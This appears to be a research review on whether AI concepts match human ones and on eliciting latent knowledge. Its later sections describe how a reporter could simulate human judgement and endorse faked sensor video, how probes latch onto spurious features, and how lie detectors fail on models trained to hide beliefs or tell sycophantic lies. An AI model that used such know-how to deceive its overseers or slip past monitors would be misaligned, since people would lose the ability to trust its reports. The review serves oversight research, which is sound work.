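Research on colour words, by contrast, suggests that human categories are efficient when the measure of loss comes from human perception. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes how linguists have applied the information bottleneck to 330 standard colour chips. They represent each chip's meaning by a bell curve over neighbouring colours, which reflects how well people can tell colours apart, and compare each language's colour words with the best possible trade-off. Zaslavsky and colleagues concluded in 2018 that languages come close to that trade-off.

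No direct reply to Shani and colleagues seems to have appeared, though *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reuses their dataset to test sparse autoencoders. Shani and colleagues found no correlation between L and a model's results on a test of general knowledge. This conflicts with *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* (Conklin and colleagues, 2026), which reports that how close a model comes to optimal compression predicts its performance on a wide array of tests. However, the two papers measure compression differently. Conklin and colleagues judge it by what helps to predict text, the task the models were trained on, so a link with performance is less surprising.

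### Abstract concepts

Most of these tests use things one can point at. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested models on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "theory", which people seem to understand partly through feelings, physical experience and social life. They gave 293 of these nouns to 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and asked for four properties or associations for each. A smaller model sorted the answers into four kinds: sensory or motor, emotional or internal, social, and purely verbal. The researchers then checked whether models used each kind for the same words as people did.

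| Task | Best model | Ceiling between groups of people | Does size help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List properties, 293 nouns | 0.37 | 0.97 | No |
| List properties, 236 other abstract words | 0.33 | 0.91 | No |
| Rate 751 nouns on 14 given dimensions | 0.76 | 0.89 | Yes |

The figures are average correlations. When listing properties, models gave more verbal associations than people and fewer emotions and internal states. Having human coders do the sorting instead of the smaller model changed the correlations by only about 0.01, so the model's sorting did not cause the gap. The original human answers to the first list came from a German study, so translation may have lowered the first score a little. But the gap was almost the same in the second study, which used a different word list and coding scheme.

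The ceiling of 0.97 may be too high a standard for the models, because it compares averages over groups of people. Each model answered ten times, which is more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people. A single person would probably fall short of 0.97 too, though it's unclear by how much. But this can't fully explain the models' lower scores, because models from different companies agreed with one another much more than with people.

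In the rating task, models rated statements such as "I relate this word to morality" from 1 to 7. Larger models did better, and the best came fairly close to the ceiling. So the models have much of the relevant knowledge but don't use it as people do without being prompted to. Evidence from sparse autoencoders on two Gemma models supports this. For most dimensions, Chlapanis and colleagues found a feature that correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, and amplifying the best "social" feature made the model list more social properties. Someone who labelled that feature "social" would be roughly right about what it encodes, but could still be wrong about when the model uses it.

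Studies disagree about whether models depend more on association than people do. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) agrees with Chlapanis and colleagues that models do. It reports that when asked for the opposite of something that has none, people leave a blank, while models tend to offer an associated word such as "table". *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), by contrast, gives examples in which people pair "cat" with "meow", while models pair it with "rat", which belongs to the same category. Although that paper cautions that it has few examples, the conflict suggests that the answer depends partly on the task, as it did with listing and rating.

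### The world or the data

Overall, models match people well on broad object categories but less well on typicality, sensory detail and the free use of abstract words. There are two competing explanations for the similarities.

On the first, the structure of the world forces these concepts on any good predictor. On the second, models learn them from people. Photographers choose what to photograph and usually put one whole object in the middle of the frame. Engineers build cameras for the wavelengths that human eyes can see. Writers describe the same objects in human categories. A vision model and a language model could then both learn "car" from records of how people deal with cars, and their agreement would show little about whether other minds need the concept. (Networks might also match because their training methods all favour simple solutions, which is a fact about the methods and not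 about the world.)

Which explanation is right matters for oversight. If the first is right, people should be able to understand a model trained on almost anything, but if the second is right, the match with human concepts could disappear when developers train on self-play, simulations or raw instrument readings.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, give the second explanation a mathematical form. They assume that a set of human-interpretable concepts, each with a limited number of possible values, generates both the text so far and the next word. A network that predicts the next word perfectly then has the representation

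f(x) ≈ A · log P(c | x) + b

Here x is the text so far, log P(c | x) lists the log-probability of every combination c of concept values, and A and b are fixed. If the only concept is whether the text is about sport, evidence that moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:1 shifts the representation exactly as far as evidence that moves them from 4:1 to 16:1. The result also requires that the possible next words are varied enough and that the text nearly determines the concepts behind it.

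The theorem helps explain why simple linear probes often work on language models. Liu and colleagues assume that the concepts are human ones, but the proof doesn't depend on this assumption. If some other process generated the data, the same argument would imply that the network recovers that process's variables. The formula also can't in general be reversed to recover every probability from the representation, because twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations, while a representation typically has a few thousand numbers.

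Colour offers a way to separate the two explanations. Wavelengths of light lie on a line, with red at one end and violet at the other, but people see violet as close to red and arrange the hues in a circle because of how human vision works. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) shows that GPT-4's judgements of colour words reproduce this human pattern. The model learned about colour without seeing it as people do, so it can only have got the pattern from people. However, in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words and found that the models did not recover the sensory and motor side of human concepts, so text seems to convey that side poorly.

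The effects of training support the same conclusion. Training data and objectives affected vision models' agreement with people much more than size did, and size had little effect in the study of 77 language models. If the first explanation were right, the most capable models should be the most humanlike. But these studies replaced human-made data with other human-made data, so they can't show what would happen without human-made data.

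### Models trained on data that people did not write

AlphaZero formed human chess concepts through self-play, which is good evidence that a network can reach such concepts without copying them. But people invented the rules of chess, and human players and AlphaZero both play to win. The shared concepts may reflect this shared task more than anything about the wider world.

Programs that search for formulas have rediscovered Newton's mechanics from records of moving objects, and neural networks have identified conserved quantities without being told what to look for. But people usually choose which quantities to record, and often the operations from which a formula can be built, so these results don't fully show that machines arrive at human concepts independently.

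Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give evidence against the idea that a good predictor must find the concepts of a good theory. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, which it learned to predict accurately, and then trained it further to output the forces on the planets. The formulas that best fitted its outputs looked nothing like Newton's law of gravity and changed from one sample of planetary systems to another. This result is unsurprising if concepts depend on what one wants to predict, since a network can often predict a planet's next position from its last few without representing force.

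Results from biology look more favourable. Protein language models are trained on sequences that evolution, not people, produced. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to one such model, ESM-2, and found features that matched more than a hundred known biological concepts, including binding sites and structural motifs, although the model was trained without labels for them. Binding sites have a real biological function, and both biologists' concepts and the model's features seem to correspond to them. However, the method favours matches because it compares features with a database of human annotations. A feature with no match might be noise, something biologists have yet to discover or a concept they would never find useful.

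These cases also show that the two explanations overlap. The theory of natural latents doesn't predict that a network trained only on proteins would develop the concept of a dog, because a natural latent depends on the observables, and people choose the observables when they assemble a training set. The claim worth testing is that people and networks will learn the same concepts from the same observables.

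A more direct experiment would remove human choices from the training data while still showing the everyday world. Researchers could train a vision network, without captions or labels, on footage from cameras that nobody aims, such as ones attached to drifting balloons or animals, and then test it on the THINGS triplets. If it agreed with people about as well as a network trained on the same amount of ordinary photography, the shared concepts would more likely come from the world than from human choices. A poor score would be harder to interpret, because such footage would also contain fewer clear views of each object.

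## Telling a true translation from a convincing one

Agreement with people is a good test of a translation only where people are right. Overseers most need to know what a system has worked out that they have not, and in those cases they have nothing to compare a translation with. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this problem its best-known form. The Alignment Research Center published that report and, in *ARC's first technical report*, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

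### The guarded diamond

A diamond sits in a vault whose sensors and machinery are too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI system runs them. The system's core is a predictor, a network that predicts what the camera will show next from what it has shown so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and a search program chooses actions whose video looks good.

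A plan can look good on camera because it keeps the diamond safe or because it puts a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. Even if such fakes are rare, a search for plans that look good can find mostly fakes. Suppose one plan in a million protects the diamond and looks perfect, while one in 10,000 fakes the video and looks equally good. A search that picks at random among the perfect-looking plans will choose a fake about 99% of the time.

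The predictor must represent the trick somehow, or it could not predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases that people fully understand and hope it will also answer honestly in other cases.

Two different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator works out what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, for example, the translator checks the points inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to give the answer that a person who saw them would give.

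| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data cover only the first two rows, because nobody can supply the right label for the third. Both reporters answer those two rows correctly, so they have the same training loss. If people mislabel a few cases, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces their mistakes.

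One might try to get labels for the third row by having someone fake a video and then label it truthfully. These labels would penalise a reporter that imitates a casual viewer, but not one that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could invent. The second reporter would fail only on tricks that no person understands, perhaps involving an obscure fact about transistors, so no person could stage them for the training data.

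### Penalising complexity and computation

The answers don't distinguish the two reporters, so Christiano and colleagues looked for differences in how the reporters work. The human simulator needs a complete model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only definitions of a few human concepts in the predictor's terms. A penalty on complexity should therefore favour the translator.

But as the predictor grows, the definitions can keep getting longer while the human model stays the same size. A predictor that represents solid objects needs only a short rule for counting the people in a room. One that represents molecules needs a longer rule, and one that represents quantum fields needs an even longer one. At some point the human simulator becomes the simpler of the two. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't realistic, but they think translation could already be complex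 for existing networks.

A penalty on computation looks more promising. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to work through the human model, while the translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator might have to look at a great many of them to answer even a simple question. The penalty then works only if the training cases are so hard that imitating human reasoning takes more computation than translating. Hard cases such as encrypted messages don't help, because neither reporter could decipher them. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that better-chosen cases would work.

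They also considered penalising reporters that read the last things the predictor computes, because the human simulator, unlike the translator, needs the finished video. Suppose that a thief first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if the rigging works. Once the camera is rigged, the owner will believe the diamond is safe whether or not the thief goes on to steal it. A reporter penalised for answering late could learn to say "yes" as soon as it finds that either the diamond is safe or the owner will think so.

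Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator's answers depend only on what a viewer would see. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that a reporter can defeat this by using the internal state as a random number to choose among stories that fit the video, so that its answers vary with the state without describing it.

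These cases are all imagined, so they show only that a penalty could fail on a real network. Christiano and colleagues reject any method for which they can describe one plausible failure. Their reason is that a method that works on human-level systems might stop working soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a method meeting this standard exists, but none seems to have appeared since.

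### When an ontology changes

A system that replaces its own concepts faces a similar problem with its goals. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers a machine whose goal is to keep a region at a set temperature, and which represents temperature as the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer fundamental or even clearly defined objects, so the machine can't evaluate its goal until something translates that goal into the new physics. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

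One could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which don't change with the theory. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world, not the readings, and because an agent might manipulate the readings, which is also the vault owner's worry.

De Blanc instead looks for a map φ that turns each state of the new model into probabilities for the states of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states, weighted by those probabilities. A second map goes from the old model to the new one. A program adjusts both maps so that each model can stand in for the other. It translates a state into the other model, predicts the result of an action there, translates that result back, and compares it with the first model's own prediction. It does the same for sensor readings and measures the total mismatch with KL divergence.

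In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four places, then learns that there are five. It can see when it is at either end, but the places between look alike. In the best of ten runs, φ matched each end with its counterpart and divided the new middle place about equally between the two old inner places. The translated goal had a value of 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as hoped.

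De Blanc says that translating there and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true at the ends, but by his published figures, the middle of the five places maps back to itself only 28% of the time. The ends are recovered because the agent can see them. If both models instead contained a real diamond and a perfect fake that gave the same readings, and no action led into or out of either state, a map that swapped them would score as highly on De Blanc's measure as the correct one. He also calls the method ad hoc and accepts that it would take too much computation for large models.

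People once identified water by how it looks, tastes, freezes and boils, and chemists later identified it as H₂O. Most people would say the concept survived, but the predictions changed. The new theory implies that an electric current will split water into two parts hydrogen and one part oxygen, which the old concept gave no reason to expect. The translation theorem for natural latents requires two agents to make the same predictions, so it can cover the shared predictions about freezing and boiling but not the whole change of theory.

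A goal such as "keep the reservoir full of water" would usually carry over. But the new theory also allows for heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms have about twice the usual mass. It looks like ordinary water but is toxic in large amounts. The old concept doesn't determine whether heavy water counts as water, because nobody who used it could have distinguished the two. Someone would have to decide by asking what the reservoir is for.

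### Probes that learned something else

A linear probe is one of the simplest possible reporters, so experiments with truth probes are small tests of whether a reporter trained on easy cases stays right on others. Early results were discouraging. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to separate true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that the classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Marks and Tegmark's explanation that such probes may have found "other features that correlate with truth on their training data".

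Burns and colleagues tried to avoid human labels altogether. Their method, which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) calls contrast-consistent search, shows the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". A probe assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

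The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second rewards confidence. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to pass this test.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can pass this test. Suppose half the questions end with the word "Banana" and half with "Shed". A probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for "Banana", and the reverse for "Shed", has a loss of zero but contains no information about the answers.

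Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether training finds such probes in practice. They added the two words at random to film reviews and trained several kinds of unsupervised probe on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes classified reviews as positive or negative correctly only half the time, and many had learned to detect the added word instead. When the prompt included the opinion of an expert called Alice, the probes tracked her opinion rather than the review's. In another test, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, and almost half of the contrast-consistent probes still learned her opinion on the questions those views affected. Training can therefore produce a human simulator in practice, at least when it uses no labels.

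### Whether truth probes carry over to harder cases

Probes trained with labels do better, and several recent studies have tested by how much. They usually report the AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score near 0 means the probe almost always ranks false statements above true ones.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France." In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, these probes were nearly perfect on similar statements but scored close to 0 on negated ones. In later layers, they also handled negation and statements that joined two facts with "and".

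Counting was much harder. A typical statement was that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. Probes trained on a two-city version scored 0.57 on the five-city version, while probes trained on the five-city version scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained the information, but training on the easier cases did not locate it. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic expressions with two operations scored below 0.65 on expressions with three. Harder statements were also longer, which may explain some of the decline. The largest model had only 9 billion parameters.

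Researchers disagree about whether models have one representation of truth or many. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for different tasks mostly pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and that probes transferred between tasks only when they were well aligned. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argued that failures to transfer depend more on the model than on the probe. Poulis and colleagues report that the second paper's probes transferred well to simple logical variations of a statement but less well to harder question sets.

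In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile these results, arguing that some directions work for every kind of truth, some for several and others for only one. They also show that cosine similarity, the usual way to compare directions, can mislead. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 0.01 along another. Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8, so they seem nearly opposite, but their outputs have a correlation of 0.998 because activations barely vary along the second axis. When Ying and colleagues weighted directions by variance, the similarity between two probes explained 98% of the variation in how well they transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

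In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well among facts, definitions, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, little better than chance. Ying and colleagues collected these lies by asking the model science and mathematics questions, then asking again as a user who claimed expertise and stated a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. A probe trained on facts, definitions, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on these cases before the model's chat training and 0.62 afterwards.

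A probe trained on every kind of case, including sycophancy, did well on all of them. So a general direction does exist, but the researchers could find it only with labelled examples of the failure. Ying and colleagues accept that new kinds of deception could evade even a broadly trained detector. Some of the labels may also be wrong, because a model given an expert's opinion may really have changed its estimate, in which case it wasn't lying.

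*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) avoids much of this problem by using 13 specially trained models that say the opposite of what they believe. Cooney verified the beliefs in the models' written reasoning and checked that they carried over to new tasks. The paper tests four lie detectors. Three use activations or output probabilities, and the fourth is a judge that reads the reasoning. AISI has asked whether lie detection scales from weaker to more capable models. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie.

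On the 13 trained models, however, the three detectors that didn't read the reasoning became much less accurate. The judge still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had verified the beliefs by reading the same kind of reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. These results seem the most relevant to an overseer, since a detector that catches lies a model was instructed to tell may still miss a belief the model has learned to hide.

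### What it takes to attribute a belief

All these experiments assume that a model can believe something. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that overseers need to know a system's attitudes to whole propositions, such as its beliefs, goals and probabilities, not only which concepts are active. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Either proposition could be a goal, a belief or only a supposition.

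Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists these attitudes as they arise. To avoid arguing about whether AI systems have minds, he allows the attitudes to be very simple. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 as its goal without believing or wanting anything in the ordinary sense.

Many philosophical theories say that what an internal state represents depends on the information it carries, on how the rest of the system uses it, or on both. In the vault example, information alone can't show whether a state represents the diamond or what the owner will believe, because a state that tracks one also tracks the other in every training case. How the system uses the state might distinguish the two. Chalmers gives the example of a network trained on the board game Othello, in which researchers used probes to find activations that encoded the colour of a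 piece. When they changed the encoded colour from black to white, the network chose moves that suited a white piece, so it was using those activations to choose its moves.

Such tests can still reveal only fragments of a belief. Researchers have edited a model so that its answers place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and even recommend flying there to see it. But if someone asks which tower is in Rome, its answer doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower. Chalmers also points out that a thought log might need new notation for propositions that no human sentence expresses.

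### What each view can check

A theorem about natural latents needs no labels and, under its assumptions, guarantees that a correct translation exists, but it doesn't identify that translation. It implies that the owner's concept of the diamond is a function of the predictor's latents, but the human simulator's answer is also a function of the predictor's internal state. Testing the candidates for redundancy doesn't help either. If every camera is rigged, each one shows the diamond in place, so the appearance is redundant. If one sensor escapes the rigging, neither the appearance nor the truth can be determined from each sensor alone.

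On the second view, one would try to bound what the translation loses, but both reporters lose nothing on the training cases. A small average loss over all cases would also mean little when a search program tends to select plans that fool people. De Blanc's measure needs no labels, but it compares only predictions, so it can't detect a swap that leaves them unchanged. A compact proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried, but someone must first specify the correct output for each input, and for the hidden theft that output is what the owner is trying to find out.

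Interventions can test what a state represents without labels for the hard cases. A researcher could change the activations that the reporter reads so that its answer switches from "yes" to "no", then have the predictor forecast what happens when a hand reaches for the diamond. The hand should close on nothing if the activations represent the diamond, but should still find it if they represent only the owner's belief. However, the researcher has to know what should follow from each possibility, and the forecast has to show the difference, so the test fails if the rigged camera also fakes the hand.

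Ying and colleagues' steering experiments show why a probe's accuracy can't replace such a test. They pushed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along various truth directions while the model chose between right and wrong answers to factual questions. Most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased its preference for the right answer, while the direction that worked for every kind slightly reduced it. The direction that looks most useful for monitoring may therefore have little influence on the model's answers. The effects were small, though, and interventions can also mislead, as when the linear maps located variables the network did not use.

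On the fourth view, people would learn the predictor's concepts until they could label the hidden theft themselves. Christiano and colleagues consider having AI assistants speed up ordinary science for this purpose. But people learn through experiments and arguments, while the predictor learned through adjustments to its weights, and teaching people everything it learned might take far more computation than training it did. The researchers compare a network that predicts how a protein folds with one that can also explain why, which might take much more computation to train. If so, developers who skipped the explanation would have an advantage.

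Christiano and colleagues also consider having people adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, without first working it out for themselves. But the best model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", so people could predict every video and still not know whether the diamond was safe. They suggest that people who studied such a model for long enough might recognise the right correspondence at once, much as they might if someone gave them the source code of a simulation they lived in. But Christiano and colleagues could not describe a procedure for confirming it. Without one, a feeling of understanding is weak evidence, because a reporter trained to satisfy people would also learn to produce that feeling.
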